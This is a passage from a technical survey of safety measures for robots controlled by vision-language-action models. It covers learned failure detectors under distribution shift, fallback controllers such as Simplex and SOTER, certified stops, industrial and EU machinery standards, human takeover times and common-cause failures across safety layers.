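SAFE was tested on three VLA models in simulation and on a real Franka arm. The arm did 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. For each repeat of the experiment, some tasks were chosen at random and kept out of the detector's training. The table gives the AUROC for the version of SAFE with the running total.

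| Control policy and test | Tasks in the detector's training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO simulation | 0.727 | 0.735 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO simulation | 0.901 | 0.804 |
| π0, LIBERO simulation | 0.735 | 0.733 |
| π0, SimplerEnv simulation | 0.895 | 0.848 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.868 | 0.642 |

In simulation, SAFE performed only slightly worse on new tasks. In the LIBERO tests, however, these tasks were new only to the detector, because the VLA models had already been trained on that benchmark. On the real arm, SAFE's AUROC fell more than halfway towards chance. It was still slightly higher than that of the best alternative, which compares distances to stored successes and failures and scored 0.603, but the gap was smaller than the variation between random choices of tasks. Gu and colleagues suspect that the real tasks were too diverse for their failures to have much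 in common.

With thresholds calibrated on familiar tasks, false alarms on successful runs of new tasks also exceeded the target in three of the five tests.

After the first step, SAFE had already flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures in LIBERO. The arm has hardly moved by then, so the detector must be responding mainly to the starting scene or the instruction. This is useful if it recognises situations the control policy can't handle, but it may have learned which tasks are hard instead of what failure looks like.

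Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, show how much such a detector can depend on the kind of shift in its training data. They trained a simple classifier on OpenVLA's internal activations to recognise the last steps before a failure, using runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the camera image. In failed runs with the same kind of shift, the classifier distinguished those last steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. When the image was displaced instead of covered, the AUROC fell to 0.689. The 0.972 is itself optimistic, because the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed.

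With unaltered images, the same classifier averaged 3.32 warnings per run. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 such runs in the main experiment. But Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that about 5% of steps would exceed it, rather than 5% of runs.

### SAFECAST: adding expected changes to the data

A developer who expects clutter and unusual phrasing can record runs with both before deployment. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this for SAFE in *SAFECAST*. They built contrast sets, which are groups of variants of an ordinary task with small, deliberate changes that leave the goal the same. In simulation, they added objects that were neither mentioned in the instruction nor in the robot's way, and had ChatGPT write three paraphrases of each instruction. On a real arm, the changes included clutter, different backgrounds, a few new objects and instructions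 with a negation.

The VLA model then performs the task again under each variant, because a changed scene can change the robot's movements and the outcome. A person or the simulator labels the new runs. Developers add these runs to the detector's training data, which can improve how well its score separates failures from successes. They also add the successful runs to the calibration data, which moves the threshold.

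The simulated tests used 2,406 runs per VLA model from LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark that varies lighting, camera position, starting pose and other factors. The real-world tests involved new objects and tasks, clutter, changed lighting and different starting positions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Each score is an average over false alarm targets from 10% to 90%.

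| Test | Alarm in every run | SAFE | Varied training only | Varied calibration only | SAFECAST (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every test, but with π0 on the real arm, both scored lower than a rule that raises an alarm in every run. That rule does well because more than half of those runs failed, and F1 doesn't penalise it for stopping every successful run. Still, a detector that scores below it is missing many failures. At a false alarm target of 10%, which is closer to what an owner would tolerate, SAFECAST raised the F1 score with π0 on the real arm from 0.17 to 0.30. In simulation, it raised π0's score from 0.81 to 0.90.

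The paper reports no score for SAFE under unchanged conditions, so it doesn't show how much the shift degraded SAFE or what share of that loss SAFECAST recovered. Its measure of separation improved significantly in three of the four tests. In the fourth, OpenVLA in simulation, the gain was the largest but varied too much between repetitions to be significant. The measure covers only the thresholds the researchers tried, so it isn't comparable with the AUROC figures for SAFE above.

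Some of the improvement may also come from more data. For π0 in simulation, the contrast sets raised the number of failed runs in the training data from 16 to 31. The researchers didn't compare SAFECAST with SAFE trained on the same number of additional ordinary runs.

Some of the test shifts resemble the changes in training. On the real arm, clutter and new objects appear in both, while changed lighting and starting positions appear only in the tests. In simulation, LIBERO-Plus includes changes to the camera and starting pose that were absent from the contrast sets. But the results combine all the test shifts, so the detector may have improved mainly on the familiar kinds. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that performance may still fall when a change lies outside the contrast sets.

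Adding more kinds of change does not reliably help. The detector generally did worse when the researchers added lighting, table textures and other phrasings than when they used only extra objects and paraphrases. The paper also concludes that visual and language changes work best together, but its measures don't consistently support this. With π0, the combination had the highest F1 score but the lowest separation, 0.282 compared with 0.469 for visual changes alone.

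A detector trained entirely in simulation and calibrated on real contrast sets had an F1 score of 0.52 on the real arm, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real runs. Developers may therefore be able to collect most of the failures in simulation.

Calibrating on a mixture also changes what the guarantee covers. If half of the calibration runs have clutter and half don't, a 5% limit on false alarms applies to new runs with the same mix. The detector could meet that limit with no false alarms in tidy kitchens and a 10% rate in cluttered ones, so the limit might not hold for a family with a cluttered kitchen.

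Another option is to identify the type of shift first. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses classifiers to recognise seven predefined types of change in OpenVLA's initial input and passes the results to a separate failure predictor. Like SAFECAST, this method relies on developers to anticipate the changes.

### Assuming a limit on the shift

Robust conformal prediction keeps the original calibration runs but makes the threshold stricter to allow for shift. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses it in monitors that predict whether a system will break a rule written in temporal logic. The method calibrates on simulator runs and assumes that the real system differs from the simulator by no more than a chosen amount, measured by total variation or a related distance. Its guarantees then hold for any real system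 within that distance. The paper tests the method on a simulated swarm of drones, where a shift might be one drone deliberately ignoring the shared control strategy.

The definition of total variation shows what this protection costs. To keep false alarms below 5% when the shift may be as large as $\rho$, an engineer can calibrate for a rate of $5\% - \rho$. The smallest number of successful runs that can support the guarantee then rises quickly:

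| Largest expected shift $\rho$ | Rate to calibrate for | Successful runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 19 |
| 0.02 | 3% | 33 |
| 0.04 | 1% | 99 |
| 0.05 or more | 0% or less | No number is enough |

The stricter threshold is higher, so the detector misses more failures. For a shift of 0.2, as in the evening kitchen, only a detector that never raises an alarm could guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5% under every shift of that size.

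The engineer also has to know the limit $\rho$. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is often not known exactly beforehand, and they treat it as a setting that makes the monitor more or less cautious. The engineer could estimate $\rho$ by comparing the detector's scores for successful runs in the old and new conditions. But this takes many successful runs in the new conditions, and with those the engineer could recalibrate the detector instead.

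### Correcting the threshold from feedback

Adaptive conformal prediction doesn't require a limit on the shift. It raises the threshold after each false alarm and lowers it slightly after each successful run without one. For a target of 5%, a simple version is

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + c\,(f_n - 0.05)$$

where $\theta_n$ is the threshold for the $n$th successful run, $f_n$ is 1 if that run set off a false alarm and 0 if it did not, and $c$ is the step size. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and $c$ is 0.1. A false alarm then raises the threshold by 0.095, and a quiet run lowers it by 0.005, so the two balance when one successful run in 20 sets off an alarm.

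Adding up all the changes over $N$ successful runs gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_n - 0.05 = \frac{\theta_{N+1}-\theta_1}{cN}$$

The left side is the amount by which the average false alarm rate exceeds the target. The threshold can't rise far above 1, because no score exceeds 1, so the alarms stop once the threshold passes it. The right side therefore shrinks as $N$ grows, however the conditions change. With these numbers, the excess is at most about 5.5 percentage points after 200 successful runs and 1.1 points after 1,000.

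The calculation requires someone to report promptly whether each run succeeded. This is hardest after an alarm, because if the robot stops and calls its owner, nobody finds out whether it would have failed or the alarm was false. The robot could continue after some alarms to find out, but that is acceptable only when a failure would do no harm, such as when folding a towel.

The formula also controls only the long-run average false-alarm rate. Several false alarms on a dark evening push the threshold up, and the detector may then miss a slipping glass in good light the next morning. An engineer could adjust the threshold after missed failures instead, but failures are usually too rare for it to adapt quickly.

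Neither robust nor adaptive methods improve the detector's score. If failed and successful runs get similar scores in darkness, changing the threshold can only reduce false alarms by missing more failures, or catch more failures by raising more false alarms.

### Comparing detectors on the same shifts

In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) tested five detectors on the same simulated runs of π0.5. One was their own, PFD, which makes four copies of the VLA model with small random changes to some of the weights and measures how much the actions proposed by the copies and the original differ. UNISafe also relies on disagreement, but PFD doesn't require training additional networks.

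The 6,000 runs covered twelve shifts, with three types of change in each of four task suites. Either the objects were in new positions, the surroundings were different, or the objects had a different colour, texture or size. For each suite, Lee and Har calibrated the detectors on 50 successful runs without a shift, aiming for 5% false alarms, and left the thresholds unchanged. The table gives the AUROC for four of the shifts and the average over all twelve. "Action entropy" is the action score from FIPER, and "action variance" measures the spread of several actions sampled from the unmodified model.

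| Shift | PCA-kmeans | Random network distillation | Action entropy | Action variance | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks, objects moved | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.837 | 0.943 | 0.961 |
| Object tasks, objects moved | 0.369 | 0.604 | 0.428 | 0.484 | 0.640 |
| Spatial tasks, new surroundings | 0.948 | 0.927 | 0.888 | 0.794 | 0.823 |
| Long tasks, objects look different | 0.362 | 0.542 | 0.914 | 0.849 | 0.878 |
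| Average of twelve shifts | 0.625 | 0.736 | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.866 |

PFD performed best on average, but no detector was best in every setting. PCA-kmeans performed best when the surroundings changed in the spatial tasks, but it did worse than chance in the long tasks with altered objects, where it tended to give higher failure scores to successful runs than to failed ones.

The thresholds caused additional errors. In the object tasks with altered objects, action entropy separated failed from successful runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.848, but its balanced accuracy with the original threshold was 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Recalibrating the threshold could have recovered much of that loss. It would have helped much less when the objects moved, because three of the five scores were then below chance.

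The ranking of detectors changed again on a real robot arm. Lee and Har trained π0.5 to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black cup. Over 50 runs, random network distillation had a balanced accuracy of 90.8%, compared with 82.5% for PFD. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliarity is a better sign of failure when the robot has only one task in a fixed setting.

PFD also needs tuning for each robot. In simulation, it worked best when the random changes to the weights had a strength of 0.6. On the real arm, the best strength was 0.1, and at 0.3 the AUROC was 0.40. Finding the best strength took 20 successful and 10 failed runs, so a developer who chooses PFD to avoid collecting failures may still have to collect some.

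In *VLA-FAIL* (2026), Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues compared six detectors on six real-robot tasks with two VLA models, using about 80 runs for each control policy. Their own combined detector raises an alarm if the model's last-layer features are unlike those in the training data, or if successive action chunks are repeatedly inconsistent. The main score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real, across all possible alarm thresholds. A perfect score is 1. With the VLA model X-VLA, STAC, one of the other detectors, scored 0.98 on a task with cups but 0.18 on one with a drawer. The combined detector scored 0.93 and 0.91 on the same two tasks.

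With π0.5, however, the combined detector scored only 0.63 on the cups and 0.68 on the drawer. This measure also depends on how often the control policy fails, so the detector may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a good average in a published comparison is weak evidence that a detector will suit another robot. A developer has to test the detector with the robot's own VLA model and tasks.

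### Shifts that the tests leave out

Most of these tests change the camera's view or the instruction, through moved objects, new colours and textures, clutter, different surroundings and lighting, covered or displaced images, paraphrases and new tasks. Some changes were too mild to test a detector. When Mahato and Ren altered the image's colours, OpenVLA completed all 100 runs, so there were no failures to detect.

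SAFE, SAFECAST and Lee and Har's comparison do not test detectors with people walking through the scene or with changes to the robot, such as worn gripper pads or a loose joint. An action filter can cause a further shift, since its corrections may put the arm in positions that never occurred during calibration. A developer who plans to use a filter should therefore record the calibration runs with the filter on.

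Retraining the VLA model is a particular problem for detectors that read its internal state. Gu and colleagues had to train separate detectors for two versions of π0 because the two versions represented their inputs differently. After an update, a detector may need retraining as well as a new threshold, and retraining SAFE requires collecting failures again.

The real-robot results also come from batches of separate trials rather than months of service in one home. Such trials can show how a detector responds to a black cup, but not whether its scores drift as the gripper pads wear and the camera works loose.

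## Fallback controllers, certified stops and human takeover

When a failure detector raises an alarm or a barrier filter finds no permitted command, control of the motors has to pass to a simpler controller, a circuit that cuts the power or a person. Each needs time to act and can be called on too late.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha set out the usual arrangement for fallback controllers in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

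In a sorting program, for example, a fast, unproven routine sorts a list, and a short check confirms that the result is in order and complete. If the check fails, the system discards the result and runs a slow routine that has been proved correct, so the list always ends up sorted. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide presentation of Sha's paper, Foo concludes that reliability depends more on having a simple, reliable core than on how different the two versions are.

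A robot can't undo a motion it has already made, so a fallback controller has to take over before anything goes wrong. The Simplex architecture combines a main controller that performs well but may be unsafe, a trusted fallback controller, and a decision module that switches to the fallback while it can still keep the robot safe. Engineers call this general approach runtime assurance.

### When to switch

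Suppose a wheeled robot is driving towards a kitchen counter at its top speed of 1 m/s. Its fallback controller brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 0.25 m to stop. The decision module checks the robot's state every 0.1 seconds, and the fallback also runs every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, a full period passes before the next check and another before the fallback acts. The robot covers 0.2 m in that time, so the module has to switch to the fallback whenever the robot is less than 0.45 m from the counter.

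| Event | Distance to the counter |
|---|---|
| The check passes | 0.46 m |
| The next check fails, and the module switches | 0.36 m |
| The fallback gets its turn and starts braking | 0.26 m |
| The robot stops | 0.01 m |

Looking only one period ahead would lower the threshold to 0.35 m. The check at 0.36 m would then pass, and braking would start at 0.16 m, which is too late.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, built a programming framework around this rule. If $\Delta$ is the time between checks and $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ is the safe set, the module switches to the fallback when

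$$\text{Reach}(s_t, *, 2\Delta) \not\subseteq \phi_{\text{safe}}$$

The left side is the set of all states that the robot could reach from its present state $s_t$ within two periods. The asterisk means "under any commands whatever". Desai and colleagues prove that a robot that starts in a suitable state never leaves the safe set, provided that three main conditions hold:

- The decision module runs every $\Delta$ seconds, and both controllers run at least that often.
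- From any state in the safe set, the fallback can keep the robot in the set indefinitely.
- From any state in a smaller set, $\phi_{\text{safer}}$, no sequence of commands can take the robot out of the safe set within two periods.

For the robot at the counter, the second condition means that the safe set must exclude states in which the robot is still clear of the counter but moving too fast to stop. The third lets the module return control to the main controller once the robot is well clear, without having to take control back immediately. A fallback that only brakes would satisfy the proof but leave the robot stopped at the counter, so the fallback also has to back the robot away to get it working again.

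The proof assumes nothing about the main controller except the range of commands it can issue. A VLA model could therefore take that role, and developers could retrain it without repeating the proof. But the module has to be cautious, because it must allow for the worst command the model could give, however unlikely.

### Results from SOTER's drones

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a drone patrolling a simulated city and in flights with real drones. They used the framework three times in the same drone, to protect its route planning, flight control and battery. The battery module's fallback lands the drone, which shows that a fallback need not be a stop. It takes over if two more checking periods at the highest possible power use would leave too little charge to land from the drone's maximum height.

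On a circuit of four points, the fast flight controller took 10 seconds on average but could hit obstacles. The fallback alone took 24 seconds, and the two combined took 14.

In a longer test, the drone flew about 1,500 km in 104 simulated hours. The main controllers were in control for more than 96% of the time, and fallbacks prevented 109 potential failures. The drone also crashed 34 times. Desai and colleagues found that every crash happened because the computer did not run the fallback in time after the decision module had switched to it. If the 34 crashes are separate from the 109 prevented failures, nearly a quarter of the switches ended in a crash.

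These crashes do not contradict the proof, because its first condition was not met. If the fallback starts even 0.05 seconds late, the robot hits the counter at 0.4 m/s. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which runs each program by a set deadline, would prevent such crashes, but they did not test one.

The test city was also easier than a kitchen because the software knew every obstacle in advance, nothing but the drone moved, and there was no wind. The proof also assumes that the estimate of the drone's position is correct. A robot arm holding a glass among people would first need a fallback that is safe from every state in which it might take over. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), which moves the framework to the Robot Operating System, suggests that the fallback could use only reliable sensors to bring a robot to a safe state. That would help if the main controller's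 camera had failed, but a fallback without a camera may not be able to find a place to put the glass down.

### Safe-ROS and its verified stop

A simpler fallback only stops the robot. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) adds one to a small wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear waste store. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot. A separate program, the safety instrumented function, reads the laser scanner and requests a stop when an obstacle is within 5 cm. A third program, the interceptor, passes velocity commands from the navigation software to the motors until a stop request arrives, then sends zero velocity instead.

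The safety program has a single rule, so it easily meets Anderson's requirement that a checking mechanism be small enough to analyse. Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, to verify

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{too close} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{stopped})$$

They also proved that a simplified model of the interceptor replaces every command with zero velocity after a stop request.

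The $\mathbf{F}$ in the formula sets no time limit, so a robot that stopped an hour later would still satisfy the formula. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that their model checker can't express deadlines. The program also records the belief "stopped" straight after sending the stop request, without measuring whether the wheels are still turning. The time matters a great deal at 5 cm, because with a reaction delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², a robot can stop in that distance only if it is moving at less than about 0.23 m/s.

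The design also appears to fail open. The interceptor lets the robot drive unless it receives a stop request, so if the safety program crashes or loses its connection, the robot keeps driving without protection, even though both proofs would still hold. A common remedy is to have the safety program send a regular "all clear" signal and to stop the robot when the signal ceases.

In simulation, the safety program stepped in so often that Benjumea and colleagues had to adjust the navigation software to keep the robot out of tight spaces. In the laboratory, the robot stopped every time they moved cones and barrels into its way, though they don't report the number of trials. They also caution that stopping doesn't guarantee safety, since the robot may stop next to a hazard.

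### Where a stop leaves the robot

Engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the robot brakes, then removes it. A category 2 stop brakes the robot and leaves the power on so the motors can hold its position. The best choice depends on what the robot is doing.

| Situation | Effect of cutting the power at once | Safer ending |
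|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm with brakes and an empty gripper | The brakes hold the arm | Often the power cut itself |
| Arm carrying a hot pan | The pan stays in the air or falls, depending on the gripper | Slow down, put the pan on a clear surface, then stop |
| Balancing humanoid | The robot falls, possibly on someone | Step to a stable stance or crouch, then cut the power |
| Mobile robot in a fire exit | The robot blocks the exit | Drive clear, then stop |

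The safer ways to stop all need some part of the robot to keep working. For example, a robot carrying a pan can put it down only if the arm and gripper work and it knows of a clear surface. If a failed camera caused the alarm, the robot can't look for a clear surface. It could reserve one before picking up the pan and remember the way back, but somebody may have put a plate there since. A designer therefore needs several fallbacks in order of preference, each requiring less working equipment than the one before. Cutting the power comes last because it works when almost everything else has failed.

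### Safety functions outside the model

Industrial robots have long had safety functions that don't depend on the program that controls the motion. These functions run on separate safety-rated hardware, typically with two channels that check each other, so a VLA model can't switch them off by outputting a different action.

A person presses an emergency stop button to trigger a category 0 or category 1 stop. Safe torque off keeps the motor drive from producing torque. It doesn't brake, so an arm that would sink under its own weight also needs mechanical brakes. Speed monitoring stops the robot if its measured speed exceeds a limit. Speed and separation monitoring measures the distance to the nearest person and slows or stops the robot when that distance becomes too short.

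Manufacturers rate safety functions such as certified stops by how often they fail dangerously. Performance level d in ISO 13849-1, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. This figure concerns hardware faults. It does not cover the errors a learned detector is likely to make, such as failing to recognise a crouching person when the camera is working perfectly. A laser scanner avoids much of this problem because it reacts to anything solid in a defined zone without having to identify it.

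### The protective distance

For speed and separation monitoring, the robot has to begin stopping while the person is still far enough away. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gives the formula for the minimum distance. According to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 Humanoid Safety Standards*, a website on liability for humanoids, ISO 10218-2:2025 has absorbed that specification. For constant speeds, the formula is

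$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $v_h$ is the speed of the person towards the robot and $v_r$ the speed of the robot towards the person. The system takes time $T_r$ to react, and the robot then takes time $T_s$ to stop, covering a distance $S_s$ while braking. The last three terms are allowances. $C$ is for how far a hand can reach into the monitored zone before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the specification sets it at 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.

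Suppose the robot moves at 0.5 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in 0.3 seconds, and the allowances add up to 0.2 m. With steady braking, $S_s$ is half of $0.5 \times 0.3$, or 0.075 m. The right-hand column shows the effect of waiting one more second for a large model to analyse the image.

| Part of the distance | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 1.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot has stopped | 0.64 m | 2.24 m |
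| Robot moves before it brakes | 0.05 m | 0.55 m |
| Robot moves while braking | 0.075 m | 0.075 m |
| Allowances | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Total | 0.97 m | 3.07 m |

One second of inference adds 2.1 m to the distance the robot must keep from people. In a kitchen three metres wide, the robot would have to stop whenever anybody was in the room. Slowing the robot down removes only part of this distance, because most of it comes from the person's movement. At 0.1 m/s and with the same braking force, the system with slow inference would still need about 2.2 m. A large model can still be useful for planning a route that avoids people, but a faster system has to provide the protective stop.

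The formula also works only if the sensor detects the person and the assumed approach speed is high enough. With the fast system, a child running at 3 m/s would need 1.53 m of separation, more than half a metre beyond the distance calculated from the standard speed.

### Standards for industrial robots and humanoids

A new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, came out in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself and part 2 its integration into a workplace. BSI, the British standards body, says in a project proposal that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and that ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance actively. A reader commenting on the website The Robot Report quotes the new definition of an industrial robot and points out that it now includes an arm on a mobile platform. On that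 reading, the 2025 edition can apply to a humanoid's arms but does not cover the risk of it falling over.

A report by the engineering association IEEE (2025) describes the same gap more generally. Most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without active balancing, but a walking humanoid must balance constantly.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap for industrial sites. It covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft at ISO stage 30.20, which means that committee members had begun to review it, with further drafts and votes to come. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a component supplier in the working group, says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline,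 which points to completion in mid-2028. Humanoid Liability estimates 2027. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it as a European standard.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For household robots, ISO refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482. The draft would cover a humanoid in a closed canteen kitchen, but it excludes hazards from handling dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids. That exclusion might well extend to a pan of burning oil. A second part will cover how companies install and use such robots.

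### Learned safety functions in EU law

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on Machinery* (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Part A of its Annex I covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, as well as machines that have such systems built in. An outside body must assess the conformity of everything in Part A, even if the manufacturer follows a standard.

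Annex III adds design requirements. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. The system must also record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure these data remain available for a year.

"Self-evolving" could mean only systems that keep learning after they are sold, which would exclude most VLA models because their weights are fixed after training. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, reads the term more broadly and includes behaviour learned entirely during training. A developer who relies on the narrow reading takes a legal risk, although the consultancy's interpretation is not binding.

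The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were originally going to apply directly to machinery in the European Union. Under Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until specific machinery standards exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP, notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

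The machinery rules also apply in Northern Ireland, so the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) includes a UK government memorandum explaining which systems count as high-risk. The AI must be a safety component, or its failure must endanger health and safety. Functions that only improve performance or convenience don't count. The machine must also belong to a category that requires outside assessment, even if the manufacturer can avoid that assessment by following a standard. The government expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions at present.

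CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), a joint industry letter, asks for a delay to the cybersecurity rules. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, reports that industry also wanted the AI provisions delayed by at least 24 months. The July amendment changes only three articles of the Machinery Regulation, none of which sets the regulation's start date, and the UK memorandum of August still gives that date as 20 January 2027.

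These rules give developers a reason to keep learned components out of safety functions. If a warehouse robot has a learned control policy but a conventional laser scanner and a safety-rated controller stop it near people, the safety function contains no machine learning. If the stop is instead triggered by a neural network that recognises people in camera images, that network probably belongs in Part A and needs outside assessment. The control policy is harder to classify because its failure could also endanger someone. Its classification may depend on how much of that danger the conventional functions remove.

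### Handing over to a person

A robot that has run out of safe options can ask a person to take over. The best-known measurements of how long this takes come from automated driving. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when prompted. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading a magazine. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. The drivers were under no time pressure. People react faster in an emergency, but a driver who takes the wheel quickly may not yet understand the situation.

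If a person needs 4.6 seconds to take over, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels more than two metres in that time. A glass that starts to slip hits the floor long before then, so takeover can't replace a fast fallback. The robot has to reach a state it can hold, such as standing still with the pan on the counter, and only then ask for help. It should be able to wait for minutes, because the slowest person's response time matters more than the median. A remote operator may also be unable to see what is behind the robot if the camera is on its head.

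Supervisors can instead watch continuously and step in when necessary, but attention fades when little happens. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. SOTER's fallbacks had to prevent a failure about once an hour. A person with the same job would watch a drone fly normally for nearly the whole hour, then have a second or two to react.

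Requests for approval have a different weakness, which is that saying yes can easily become a habit. If 199 of 200 requests are harmless, a supervisor who approves everything will be right 99.5% of the time and will work faster than a colleague who reads each one. The approval log will look the same for both until a harmful request arrives. False alarms from failure detectors have a similar effect. Qin and colleagues simulated approvals at random, so their results can't show how strong this effect is in practice.

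Airport X-ray machines test screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into images of real luggage and recording whether the screener notices. A robot's operator could similarly insert harmful requests and measure what share the supervisor rejects. The supervisor's answers to these test requests would not reach the motors. Reviewing fewer requests would probably help the supervisor notice harmful ones. If the rule set already blocks knives near people and allows empty-handed driving, the supervisor needs to judge only the cases in between.

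### Layers that fail together

Developers often combine several of these protections and expect each to catch what the others miss. Suppose one layer misses 10% of hazards and another misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both layers miss $0.1 \times 0.2 = 2\%$ of hazards. But if both depend on the same faulty camera, the second may miss every hazard that the first misses. Together they would then miss 10% of hazards, the same as the first layer alone.

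Most real systems lie somewhere in between. Say a dirty lens hides 5% of hazards from both layers, and their other misses are independent. The first layer then misses about 5.3% of the visible hazards and the second about 15.8%, which keeps their overall rates at 10% and 20%. The joint rate is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053 \times 0.158 \approx 0.058$$

or almost three times the 2% that multiplication suggests. Even a second layer that never missed a visible hazard would leave the 5% untouched. Cleaning the lens, or giving one layer a different sensor, would do more.

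A common-cause failure occurs when one fault disables several components. Safe-ROS is exposed to this risk because its navigation software and safety program share one laser scanner and one computer. The two programs are written in different languages, so they are unlikely to contain the same bug, but a blocked scanner would leave both without its data. Benjumea and colleagues consider this shared hardware acceptable only for a prototype and recommend separate processors and sensors for real deployment. SOTER's three protected modules similarly rely on trusted estimates of the drone's state. The proof that the modules work in combination is valid, but a wrong position estimate can make route planning and flight control fail together.

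Some shared causes of failure are harder to spot than a shared sensor. Two neural networks with separate cameras may both have been trained on images with no wheelchair users. A safety scanner and an emergency stop may share a power supply. This is harmless if the robot stops safely when it loses power, but a humanoid on a staircase could fall.

A developer can check whether two safety layers tend to fail together by testing both on the same hazards and counting how often both miss. If one layer misses 10% of hazards and the other misses 20%, a test with 200 hazards should produce about 4 joint misses if the failures are independent and about 20 if they overlap completely. Testing each layer separately can't distinguish these cases. The tests must also include shared causes of failure, such as dirt on the lens, low sun and an overloaded computer, because two layers that look independent in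 a clean laboratory may still fail together in a steamy kitchen.
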